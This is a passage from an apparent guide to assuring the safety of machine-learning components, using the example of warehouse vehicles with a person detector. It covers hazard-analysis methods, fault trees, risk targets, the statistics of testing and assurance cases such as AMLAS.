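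The lifecycle level is a useful addition because it makes a team consider the labellers and the data collectors one by one. The new guide words help less, because "wrong" mostly restates the question, whereas "late" can prompt an idea that nobody had. Qi and colleagues also had trouble connecting the levels. They propose looking for the same guide word at two levels, but concede that this works only if the analysts happened to choose the same word. Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes and effects by probabilities, but the values they use are illustrative. They did not run an ordinary HAZOP on the robot for comparison, so the study shows that the method produces sensible entries but not that it finds more than an ordinary HAZOP would.

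In the same underwater project, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used the extended HAZOP to find hazards, then quantitative fault trees to work out how reliable the learned classifier had to be. By 2023, however, the lead developer of HILLS had built DeepSTPA with other colleagues, having decided that STPA was "arguably more effective for complex systems" with learned parts.

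The best data on how much work a HAZOP takes comes from studies of robots. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applied guide words to diagrams of how people and robots interact. For a mobile factory robot with an arm, the analyst considered 1,694 deviations, judged 768 worth interpreting and identified 21 hazards. For a second factory robot, another analyst considered 2,520 deviations, interpreted 152 and identified 28 hazards. Each study took less than half a month of one person's work. The large difference in how many deviations seemed worth interpreting suggests that the number of rows in a HAZOP table is a poor measure of thoroughness.

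Guiochet also compared the results with those of a simpler method. For a robot that helps patients stand and walk, a workshop of experts had already drawn up a preliminary list of hazards. Analysis with the guide words found every hazard on that list and others, including the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

Guiochet reports that the diagrams did not record the surroundings. The same scene therefore produced the same rows in bright and in dim light, which matters a great deal for a camera. The warehouse team can address this by adding the operating conditions to the list of quantities. The guide word "less" then applies to light, and "other than" to clothing.

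### A fault tree for a collision

A fault tree for the warehouse begins with the event that everyone wants to prevent and works down through "any of" and "all of" branches:

- **The vehicle strikes a person**, through any of:
  - Neither device reports the person, which needs both of:
    - the detector misses the person
    - the scanner fails to register the person
  - A device reports the person but the vehicle does not stop in time, through any of:
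    - the brakes fail
    - the floor is wet
    - the computer passes the report on too late
  - Someone restarts the vehicle while a person is in front of it

The fault tree shows that a wet floor alone can cause a collision, while a missed detection causes one only in combination with a second failure. Engineers can also use the tree to estimate the probability of a collision. Where any one of several events is enough, they add the events' probabilities, which gives a close estimate if the events are rare. Where all the events must occur, they multiply, but they can use each event's individual probability only if the events are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the other more likely.

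Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 10,000 and the scanner, taken alone, also fails in 1 encounter in 10,000. The fleet has 1.5 million encounters a year. For simplicity, assume that nobody steps aside.

| | Independent failures | Dust or reflective clothing affects both |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters the detector misses | 150 a year | 150 a year |
| Encounters in which the scanner fails | 150 a year | 150 a year |
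| Scanner's failure rate when the detector has missed | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Encounters in which both fail | 0.015 a year, or one in 67 years | 1.5 a year |

Assuming independence changes the answer by a factor of 100. The first two rows do not show this difference, so a provider that tested each device separately would get the same results in both cases.

This can happen even if the devices do not influence each other. Suppose that 1 encounter in 100 happens in dusty air, that each device fails in 1 of every 100 dusty encounters, and that neither ever fails in clean air. Each device then fails in 1 encounter in 10,000 overall, as specified. But all the failures occur in the same 15,000 dusty encounters, where the scanner fails in 1 of every 100 that the detector misses. Reflective clothing could have the same effect, since strips that interfere with a camera can also dazzle a laser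 receiver.

A shared cause can also prevent an improvement to the detector from reducing collisions. Suppose instead that the 1.5 double failures all involve one kind of reflective jacket. If the provider retrains the detector and eliminates 135 of its 150 yearly misses, but none involving that jacket, the miss rate falls by 90% while the number of collisions stays the same.

Analysts can correct the tree by drawing dust as a single event that feeds both branches, which shows that one cause can defeat two safeguards. In aviation, the search for shared causes is a separate task called common cause analysis. *State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI*, by Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa, includes it in a review of safety methods. If no cause in the provider's tree feeds more than one branch, the analysts have probably not looked for shared causes.

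To measure the effect, testers have to run both devices together in the conditions most likely to impair both, and record what the scanner does whenever the detector misses. Fleet records are not enough, because a vehicle can save an image when the scanner brakes and the detector has reported nobody, but nothing triggers a recording when both devices fail. A bumper that stops the vehicle on contact would leave a record of those cases and reduce the injury. It works by touch, so dust and clothing should not affect it.

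The events at the bottom of a fault tree are usually hardware failures with known rates, and *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes fault trees as especially effective for systems dominated by hardware. "The detector misses the person" is a different kind of event, because a detector's miss rate holds only for a particular mix of postures, light and clothing. Analysts should therefore split the event by condition and give each part its own miss rate and its own share of the encounters. If they use a single figure from the provider's test report, the tree's result will reflect the mix of conditions in the tests.

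### What the comparisons found

Several studies have applied more than one method to the same system. Sulaman and colleagues used FMEA and STPA on a car system that warns of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. The paper's text reports 13 hazards found by both methods, 8 only by FMEA and 9 only by STPA. However, the table that matches the two lists has 30 rows, with 11 hazards found only by STPA and 8 only by FMEA. The counts differ because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries.

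The two methods differed less in the kinds of hazard they found than defenders of STPA might expect. FMEA found about as many software hazards as STPA, but no component-interaction hazards that STPA had missed. STPA described causes in more detail, especially delayed or missing signals, while FMEA gave the team a way to rank its findings. Neither method found a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but that explanation is weak because the system begins by warning the driver.

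One person did the FMEA and another did the STPA, so some of the differences may come from the people rather than the methods. Rismani and colleagues studied a text-to-image product at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with content filters, and use by an artist. The same lead analyst applied both methods at every stage, taking 10 to 12 hours each time, and could easily have carried ideas from one to the other.

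The analysis produced 47 failure modes with FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA. The equal totals mean little, because the researchers had limited which steps and commands they examined. Both methods revealed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, including those that particular social groups use. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for safety requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters. It also showed that the product team never saw the filter's results on finished images. FMEA was more thorough at going through a process step by step.

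*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) had participants apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to safety-critical software. STPA scored 12% higher than FMEA and 21% higher than fault trees for effectiveness, but on average it took 22 minutes longer than FMEA and 28 minutes longer than fault trees. Participants found the three about equally easy to understand and use. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) assessed the four methods for automatic emergency brakes by how readily engineers would accept them, so it does not show which method finds the most hazards.

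This evidence modestly favours STPA for interactions and people, and is good reason not to rely on any single method. It contains almost nothing specific to learned components. In the car study, the analysts treated object detection as a single component that could break down, send a wrong signal or send it late. No entry covered a posture that was missing from the training data, and neither method would have led the analysts to add one unless they already knew that detectors fail in that way.

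Methods also have to suit the people who will use them. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani et al.) reports interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Many already knew something like FMEA and liked its fixed order of steps. They objected that it did not prompt them to consider how people interact with the system, and that its effects column did not record who would suffer the effects. They were also uneasy about scoring likelihood, and one said that a risk might be 10% or 90% likely for all anyone knew. They expected STPA to need more training and more cooperation between teams. Most interviews lasted about an hour and recorded first impressions, so they are better evidence of whether practitioners would adopt these methods than of whether the methods improve safety.

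### Choosing and combining methods

Companies that can afford it use several methods. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the self-driving car company drew on fault trees, FMEA and STPA, and developed its own method for the software that decides how the car behaves. A smaller provider can choose among these methods based on what it needs to find out.

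| What the provider needs to know | Method | Who should do it | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which commands, people and missing reports could cause harm | STPA | People who know the whole operation, including floor staff | Supervisors, retraining team, vehicle controller |
| What can go wrong at each step of a known process, or in each physical part | FMEA | The people who do the step or build the part | Labelling, testing, brakes, camera mount |
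| How a flow of data or material can depart from what the designers intended | HAZOP | A mixed team from both ends of the flow | Images to the detector, training images, light levels |
| Whether several safeguards can fail together, and how often | Fault tree | Safety engineers with test data | Detector and scanner both missing a person |

STPA should come first. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting it before FMEA because interactions between a system's parts are harder to change later than the parts themselves. For example, moving a restart button or giving the retraining team better reports is much easier at the design stage than after 100 vehicles are in service. FMEA can follow once the steps of the training process are settled. HAZOP is worth adding wherever data passes from one team or device to another, and a provider short of time can shorten it by focusing on those handovers.

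Providers should build the fault tree after the other analyses have found causes to put in it. A fault tree is worth the effort for any event that could kill someone and that more than one safeguard is supposed to prevent. A provider with time for only two methods would do best to use STPA and one fault tree for collisions, and to add the rows on labelling and test data from a published FMEA template.

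Where possible, different people should carry out the different methods, because a second analyst may notice things the first missed. The provider should then merge the results into one numbered list of hazards and causes, and follow up each entry that appears in only one analysis. For example, if dust appears only in the HAZOP, as "more" dust on the lens, the provider should add it to the fault tree as a shared cause, add a row for cleaning the sensors to the FMEA, and add the cleaner to the STPA diagram.

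## Setting safety targets and testing against them

The provider can use a fault tree to estimate how often the warehouse vehicles will hit someone, but not to decide how often is acceptable. Once an acceptable rate has been set, the provider can calculate how many people the detector may miss and how many trials are needed to show that it misses no more than that.

### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

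The provider is badly placed to choose the limit alone, because a loose limit saves it money but exposes warehouse staff to more injuries. Sometimes a law or regulator has already set the limit. Otherwise, the insurers who run the certification scheme could set it after consulting employers and workers' representatives, and publish their reasons. They could base it on how well people do the same job, on how safe existing products are, or on an absolute rate.

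A comparison with human drivers is the easiest to explain, but it needs good records of how people perform, and even road crash records have gaps. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock put American drivers at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about 382 after allowing for unreported ones. A driverless car with 250 crashes over that distance would be worse than human drivers by the first figure but better by the second. Human performance can also be a low standard. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) say that human surgeons are so prone to failure that a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk.

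For products with learned components, Dong and colleagues suggest a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which requires the product to be at least as safe overall as a conventional system or a person doing the same job. Here, the new vehicles could be compared with driverless trucks that rely on laser scanners alone. The principle's weakness is that the new vehicles could meet it by hitting fewer people in total, even if they hit more of those who crouch.

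Civil aviation requires an absolute rate of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that just meets this limit has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The limit is not excessively strict, because each aircraft has many critical systems.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as roughly the most a worker should face, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, employers must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose 500 people work among the vehicles and one injury collision happens every ten years. Each person then has a 1 in 5,000 chance of injury a year. If 1 in 20 injuries were fatal, the yearly risk of death would be 1 in 100,000, so the provider would still have to consider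 whether another safeguard was worth its cost. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that reliability figures are important evidence for this judgement, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

### From the target to a limit on the detector

Suppose the insurers agree on a target of at most one injury collision in ten years across the fleet of 100 vehicles. The hazard is a vehicle moving towards a person with too little distance left to stop. The fleet has 15 million encounters with people in ten years, so the target allows one injury collision per 15 million encounters, or about 6.7 per 100 million.

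The detector's permitted miss rate depends on the scanner. If the scanner fails in 1 encounter in 10,000, independently of the detector, the detector may miss 6.7 people in 10,000. If dust affects both devices, so that the scanner fails in 1 of every 100 encounters that the detector misses, the limit drops to 6.7 in a million. Without a scanner, the limit is 6.7 in 100 million. A detector that misses 1 person in 10,000 is therefore well within the limit if the failures are independent, but its miss rate is about 15 times the limit if dust affects both devices.

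These figures assume that every double failure injures someone. They also allocate the whole target to people the detector misses, leaving nothing for wet floors, worn brakes or careless restarts. If the provider reserves half the target for those causes, the detector's limit halves and the number of trials needed doubles.

The requirement must also define a miss. Littlewood and Strigini recommend a probability of failure on demand for a device that acts only when needed, and a failure rate over time for one that controls a dangerous process continuously. For the detector, each encounter with a person is a demand, rather than each video frame. If the detector finds people in 99.9% of frames, the missed frames could be isolated and harmless, or they could be consecutive and lead to a collision. A usable requirement might read: "In dry aisles lit to at least 100 lux, the detector fails to report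 an adult before the vehicle comes within 2 metres in no more than 6.7 of every million encounters."

In conventional risk management, engineers mostly take the likelihood of a failure as given. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that for a learned component this likelihood is a target, which the risk analysis must set and the developers must then meet. A provider that measures the detector first and then declares the result acceptable usually has a limit very close to its test score and no calculation linking that limit to an injury.

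### The rule of three

If a detector misses a proportion *p* of people, its chance of detecting any one person is 1 − *p*, and its chance of detecting *n* people in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want a run so long that a detector exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a miss:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The testers therefore need about 3/*p* trials without a miss, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

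| Backup for the detector | People the detector may miss | Trials needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner that fails independently | 6.7 in 10,000 | 4,500 |
| Scanner that shares a cause of failure | 6.7 in a million | 450,000 |
| None | 6.7 in 100 million | 45 million |

At two minutes per staged encounter, one vehicle could complete 4,500 trials in 150 hours. Ten vehicles working day and night would need about two months to complete 450,000 trials and about 17 years to complete the 45 million.

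If the detector misses nobody in 4,500 trials, testers have 95% confidence that its miss rate is below the limit of 6.7 in 10,000. This does not mean that the detector has a 95% probability of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test. A good detector can also fail the test. One that misses 1 person in 10,000 is well within the limit, but it has a 36% chance of missing at least one person in 4,500 trials. Testers can reduce this risk by running a longer test that allows one or two misses.

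| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance that this detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1 | 7,100 | 84% |
| 2 | 9,400 | 93% |

Providers must choose the row before they start testing. If a provider plans for no misses, gets one and then extends the test, it gets a second chance to pass that the 95% figure does not account for.

### When a clean run shows less than it seems

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent real encounters, and that the system stays the same. If 45 volunteers each walk past a vehicle 100 times in the same clothes, the 4,500 trials may provide little more evidence than 45 would. An assessor can detect such repetition by counting the different people, outfits and sites in the test log.

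Test images also have to be independent of the training images. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known pneumonia detector whose developers randomly divided 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Images of the same patients were in both the training and validation data, so the network could use what it had memorised about them. Its performance fell in later revisions that kept each patient's images in the same set.

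Schweighofer and colleagues describe an audit catalogue that the certifier TÜV AUSTRIA developed with researchers in Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first version, which covered only supervised learning (training on labelled examples) in applications of low criticality. The current version centres on what Nessler and colleagues call functional trustworthiness. This requires a definition of the application precise enough to draw random samples from, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a statistically valid test on independent samples.

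The definition has to describe how inputs arise, what technical conditions they must meet, and how to sample them. Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate why the sampling method matters with a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. In a simple random sample, the system could score 80% while misjudging every red part. If testers sample the colours equally, a score of 80% means the system judges at least 60% of the red parts correctly.

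The same thing can happen with postures. If 2% of the people the vehicles meet are crouching, a random sample of 4,500 encounters contains about 90 crouching people. Detecting all 90 shows only that the detector misses fewer than about 1 crouching person in 30. A limit averaged over all postures would therefore let the provider release a detector that is dangerous to workers who stock the bottom shelves, so the insurers' scheme needs its separate limits for each posture.

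No written definition can remove all doubt about what counts as a representative sample. Schweighofer and colleagues accept this and rely on how an "average informed user" would understand the text. A scheme owner can check the wording by asking two laboratories to use it to draw samples independently. If only one laboratory takes photographs during night shifts, the definition needs more work.

Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw new samples after training has finished. They expect information about any fixed set of test scenes to leak into training once certification depends on that set, even if the scenes are kept secret.

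Repeated attempts also weaken a test. If a provider tries ten versions of its detector, each only just short of the target, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend a correction that makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows. The insurers need this correction when a provider makes repeated attempts, but not when a vehicle must pass a separate test for each of ten postures, because a vehicle that falls short on one posture has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, however many others it passes.

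*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, a 2025 review, criticises the TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue because its full text is not public and other auditors cannot use it directly. The published principles are sound, but outsiders cannot check how strictly the certifier applies them.

The assumption that the system stays the same no longer holds once it is retrained, so failure-free trials of the old version do not automatically count towards the new one.

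### Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

Testing against an aviation safety target can take much longer than thirty years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

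Finding and fixing faults does not reduce the testing time needed by enough, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first and the rest take ever longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system under test, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault of unknown severity.

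For driverless cars, Kalra and Paddock used the death rate for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the limit. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, this would take 12.5 years. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

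In a 2025 mailing-list exchange, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation before it begins, not how to judge cars already in use. Jones's arithmetic is right, but Strigini's distinction matters more to an assessor. A provider with 10,000 warehouse vehicles could record 45 million encounters in under four months, but it would have to use warehouse workers as test subjects.

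Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. They reject readings of their work that fix the limit at one figure, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. If a requirement lies beyond the limit, society can refuse the system or openly accept a weaker requirement, at least at first. They consider that a political decision, which nobody should disguise by overstating the technical evidence.

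### Architecture, prior evidence and simulation

The provider can reduce testing most by adding a safeguard. Suppose that a contact bumper prevents injury in 9 of every 10 collisions. The detector can then miss 6.7 people in 100,000 and still meet the safety target, even if it shares a cause of failure with the scanner. Showing this takes 45,000 trials without a miss instead of 450,000.

But the provider has to show that the safeguards do not fail together. By the rule of three, the scanner must catch all of 300 people the detector misses to show that it fails for no more than 1 in 100 such people. If the detector misses 1 person in 10,000, the fleet needs 3 million encounters, or two years, to produce 300 misses. Showing that the scanner fails for no more than 1 in 10,000 of the people the detector misses would take 200 years. Ordinary operation therefore can't confirm the assumption of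 full independence in time.

Separately written programs may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who obtained 27 separately written versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely. A laser and a camera differ more than two programs written to the same specification, but a dusty aisle can impair both sensors.

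The provider can do much less testing by concentrating on the hard cases. Suppose, as before, that 1 encounter in 100 is dusty and that the scanner fails in 1 in 100 dusty encounters and in no others. If the two devices fail independently within the dusty encounters, the fleet meets its target as long as the detector misses no more than 6.7 people in 10,000 in dust. Testers can show this with 4,500 trials in dusty air without a miss, instead of 450,000 in ordinary conditions. Nessler and colleagues allow such concentrated sampling if the testers can support it with a precise mathematical argument. This argument fails if reflective jackets, as well as dust, affect both devices, or if dust is more common than the provider thought.

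Evidence from before the test can also help, but less than providers tend to hope. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure can give it only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. A good record with earlier products adds little. If a development method has succeeded six times out of six, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is 7 in 8. Strong confidence before release therefore requires other evidence, such as a simple design or many years of data on the same brakes and scanner. Strigini (2025) adds in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even expensive analyses used to support claims that accidents will be very rare often turn out to be wrong.

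Simulation can produce 45 million encounters quickly, but the value of the result depends on how accurately the simulator represents the real world. Suppose that 1 real encounter in 1,000 involves something the simulator cannot reproduce, such as a person behind a torn plastic curtain. The detector could miss all of those people and still have a perfect score in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini note that as computers make long tests easier to run, the main doubts shift to the test equipment and the method of judging whether each answer was correct.

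To show that the simulator is credible, the provider can recreate several hundred physical trials in it, including some the detector failed, and compare the results case by case. If the detector misses a dummy in a real aisle but finds it in the simulated one, the simulation is too easy. Image filters need the same check. Schweighofer and colleagues include among their typical findings a provider that simulated certain operating conditions with filters and never collected images of the real conditions.

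### Weighting robustness by expected use

Ordinary trials test the detector on individual images and don't show how it handles slightly different ones. A reliability model from 2021, which Dong and colleagues extended, is intended to account for those as well. It divides the possible inputs into small cells, each containing images similar enough to share one correct answer. For each cell, analysts estimate how likely such images are in use and what proportion of them the network gets wrong. They multiply the two figures and add the products across all cells to get the probability that the network misclassifies a random input in service.

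A simplified version with two groups shows why the weighting matters. Suppose 98% of encounters involve people standing or walking, and the detector misses 1 in a million of them. The other 2% involve people crouching, and it misses 300 in a million of those. The total is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 300, or about 7 misses per million encounters. Six of those seven involve people crouching, so further training on that group would help most.

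Dong and colleagues made the original model more practical for larger problems, added templates for safety arguments, and tried their methods on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. Some of the same researchers later chose test cases by combining expected use with robustness. They used these tests to look for errors, not to estimate a failure rate.

The model's main weakness is that analysts must estimate expected use from data they already have. If nobody has photographed staff kneeling on the shelves, images of that posture get almost no weight and the estimate is too optimistic. Small variations on known images don't cover an unfamiliar posture either. The warehouse provider could use the model to decide where to test and to support an estimate from physical trials, but should not use it in place of those trials.

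### What the technical standards ask for

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The main international guidance on using AI for functional safety is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies AI technology by how far existing safety standards can apply to it, and uses of AI by their effect on the system. The warehouse detector would rank high on the second scale because its output helps determine when to brake.

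When a developer cannot show compliance with existing standards directly, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving a model from it, and producing outputs. The developer sets acceptance criteria for each stage. The report also covers how training and test data should relate to the hazard analysis, virtual and physical testing, and supervisory functions that keep a system within safe limits. It is guidance only, and Nemko, a certification company, notes that nobody can certify a product against it. Nemko expects it to lead to standards including ISO/IEC TS 22440, a forthcoming specification.

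The car industry has a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Developers who follow it build an argument that their AI system poses no unreasonable risk. They derive safety requirements for the learned component, choose metrics and thresholds, test the component and the whole system, and re-evaluate the argument periodically during operation. The specification covers both numerical targets and qualitative arguments, which is sensible because testing can show little about very rare failures. It applies only to road vehicles, but the warehouse provider could follow the same steps.

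According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 similarly recommends probabilistic tests, most strongly for the most critical systems, but recognises that they can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

None of these documents supplies a miss rate for a person detector in a warehouse. The provider should therefore write down the target, who agreed to it, the sampling plan and the number of misses allowed, and give the assessor a dated copy before the first trial.

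## Writing the assurance case

After analysing its hazards and running its trials, the warehouse provider has a file of control diagrams, FMEA tables, trial logs and brake tests. Every document can be accurate even if the vehicle is unsafe. Suppose testers used version 3.1 of the detector's weights to measure how many people it misses, but measured the detector's speed with version 3.2, a smaller network that runs faster but misses more people. The detector passed each test, but no single version has passed both. The file also contains no argument that these tests together are enough to show that the vehicle is safe.

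An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns safety, and British regulators have long required one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "The vehicle stops within 2 metres with a full load". Evidence is a record relevant to a claim, such as a brake test report. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one. Context defines the claim's terms and the conditions under which it holds, including the software version and the type of aisle. An assumption is something the case relies on without proof.

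*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to divide the top claim of an assurance case into smaller claims until evidence can confirm each one directly. Each division needs its own justification, which is easy to leave out. Dividing "The vehicle is safe" into "The detector is safe", "The scanner is safe" and "The brakes are safe" looks complete, but none of these claims covers dust that affects the detector and the scanner together.

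Many engineers draw their cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. It shows claims as rectangles, arguments as parallelograms and evidence as circles. An indented list can hold the same content:

- **Claim: The fleet is acceptably safe in this warehouse.**
  - Context: 100 vehicles with software version 3.3, in dry, level aisles lit to at least 100 lux, at up to 2 metres per second, among adult staff
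  - Context: "Acceptably safe" means at most one injury collision in ten years across the fleet
  - Argument: The hazard analyses found three ways in which a vehicle can strike a person, and the fleet meets the target if the three together are rare enough
  - Claim 1: The analyses found every way that matters
    - Evidence: Control diagrams and scenarios from two separate teams, with a record of how they settled their differences
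  - Claim 2: The detector and the scanner both miss someone at most once in 20 years
    - Argument: The scanner fails only in dust, so both devices can fail together only there
    - Assumption: Nothing except dust impairs the scanner, and in dusty air the two devices fail independently
    - Claim 2.1: At most 1 encounter in 100 is dusty
      - Evidence: A year of readings from dust sensors in every aisle
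    - Claim 2.2: In dust, the scanner misses at most 1 person in 100
      - Evidence: 300 trials without a miss
    - Claim 2.3: In dust, the detector misses at most 3.3 people in 10,000
      - Evidence: 9,000 trials of version 3.3 without a miss
  - Claim 3: The vehicle fails to stop for a person it has detected at most once in 40 years
    - Evidence: Timing logs, full-load brake tests and the brake maker's failure records
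  - Claim 4: Someone restarts a vehicle into a person at most once in 40 years
    - Evidence: Drawings that place the restart button on the vehicle, in sight of its path

The allowances add up to the target, because one collision in 20 years plus two allowances of one in 40 years makes one in ten years. The layout also shows weak points that would be hard to see in the file of reports. The evidence for Claim 4 is far from sufficient, because drawings show where the restart button is but not that supervisors look before pressing it. The assumption under Claim 2 is also doubtful, because reflective jackets may dazzle the scanner in clean air.

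### AMLAS

Claim 2.3 rests on a single set of trials. A careful assessor will also want to know how the provider arrived at the requirement, chose the training images and kept the test images separate. In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at York published a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for arguing this part of a case. For each of its six stages, AMLAS sets out what the team should do and which records to keep. It also provides an argument pattern for each stage, which is a template of claims with blanks for the product's details.

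In the scoping stage, the team takes a safety requirement on the whole system and determines how much of it the learned component must meet. The warehouse detector must report a person before the vehicle comes within 2 metres of them. The team must also record what it expects of the scanner and brakes.

Next, the team turns this share into requirements that testers can measure on the detector's output. Performance requirements include the permitted miss rate, and robustness requirements include the postures, clothing and light in which that rate must hold. Someone who knows the warehouse then checks that a detector meeting these requirements would do its job. For example, testers might count a person as detected when the detector marks only the torso, even though the vehicle would hit the arm reaching towards it.

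At the data stage, the team must set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of its images before judging them. Relevant images come from low-mounted cameras in warehouses, not from street scenes. A complete set covers every combination of conditions that matters, an accurate set has correct labels, and a balanced set includes enough images of rare but important groups, such as crouching workers. The team divides the images into sets for development, the developers' own tests, and verification, and the developers never see the verification set.

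During model learning, the developers choose a type of network and its training settings, and log their reasons. A log that contains only the final model is suspect, because developers nearly always try several, and the rejected models show which weaknesses they knew about. During verification, people who did not train the model test it on the withheld images, and sometimes also prove mathematically how it behaves on small regions of input. If the developers study the images the model got wrong, the next test needs new images.

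The deployment stage covers installing the detector in the warehouse vehicle. Developers often compress a network to fit a small onboard computer, so the installed version may differ from the one that passed its tests on a server. The team therefore tests the installed version with the real camera. It also checks that a person or system monitors the assumptions, and decides what the vehicle will do when the detector is wrong.

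AMLAS makes omissions easier to see, but it does not provide a miss rate and cannot prevent a team from filling a good template with poor content. It also takes the system's safety requirements as given. If the provider never thought of staff kneeling on the shelves, all six stages can go well and still produce a convincing argument for a detector built to the wrong requirements.

### From the detector to the whole vehicle

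The University of York's *SACE* (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) addresses that gap. It also combines activities with argument patterns, but covers the whole system. The team defines the operating context, looks for hazardous scenarios in it, and decides how the system should operate safely in each. The team then carries the resulting safety requirements through the design, deals with hazardous failures, and verifies the result. AMLAS is used for any learned components in the design.

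One stage of SACE covers what happens when a system leaves the conditions it was designed for. If a vehicle could follow a pallet onto a wet loading dock, the case must include a claim, supported by evidence, that the vehicle will detect this and stop. It is not enough that the product description excludes loading docks.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli and colleagues at York, builds on both methods and extends the approach to general-purpose models. It places an ethical argument, about who benefits from a system and who bears its risks, above the technical ones. In the warehouse, the operator saves on wages while the staff bear the risk of collisions, so a risk that looks acceptable on average may still be unfair. Another York project, AMLAS-RL, adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, because the original mainly concerned networks trained on labelled examples.

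### One argument for two EU laws

Neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation mentions assurance cases. Locherer and colleagues propose one anyway, as a way to meet both. What they call an efficient assurance argument is one that an assessor with limited time can check piece by piece, without retesting the whole system. They give it four characteristics:

- The provider builds the argument during development, and reuses tools and methods that others already trust.
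- Precise claims turn each safety requirement into a property that someone can measure on the model.
- An assessor can understand and check the model, its task and the assumptions about its surroundings.
- A rigorous chain of reasoning connects every claim to its evidence.

The saving comes from writing each part once and using it in both technical files.

| Part of the case | What machinery law asks for | What the AI Act asks for |
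|---|---|---|
| Claims and context | Capabilities and limits of data-driven safety controls | Purpose, performance metrics and thresholds |
| Hazard analyses | Methods of risk assessment and protective measures | Risk management throughout the product's life |
| Trial logs | Verification reports and test results | Validation and testing procedures |
| Indicators checked in service | Measures to maintain conformity | Monitoring after sale |

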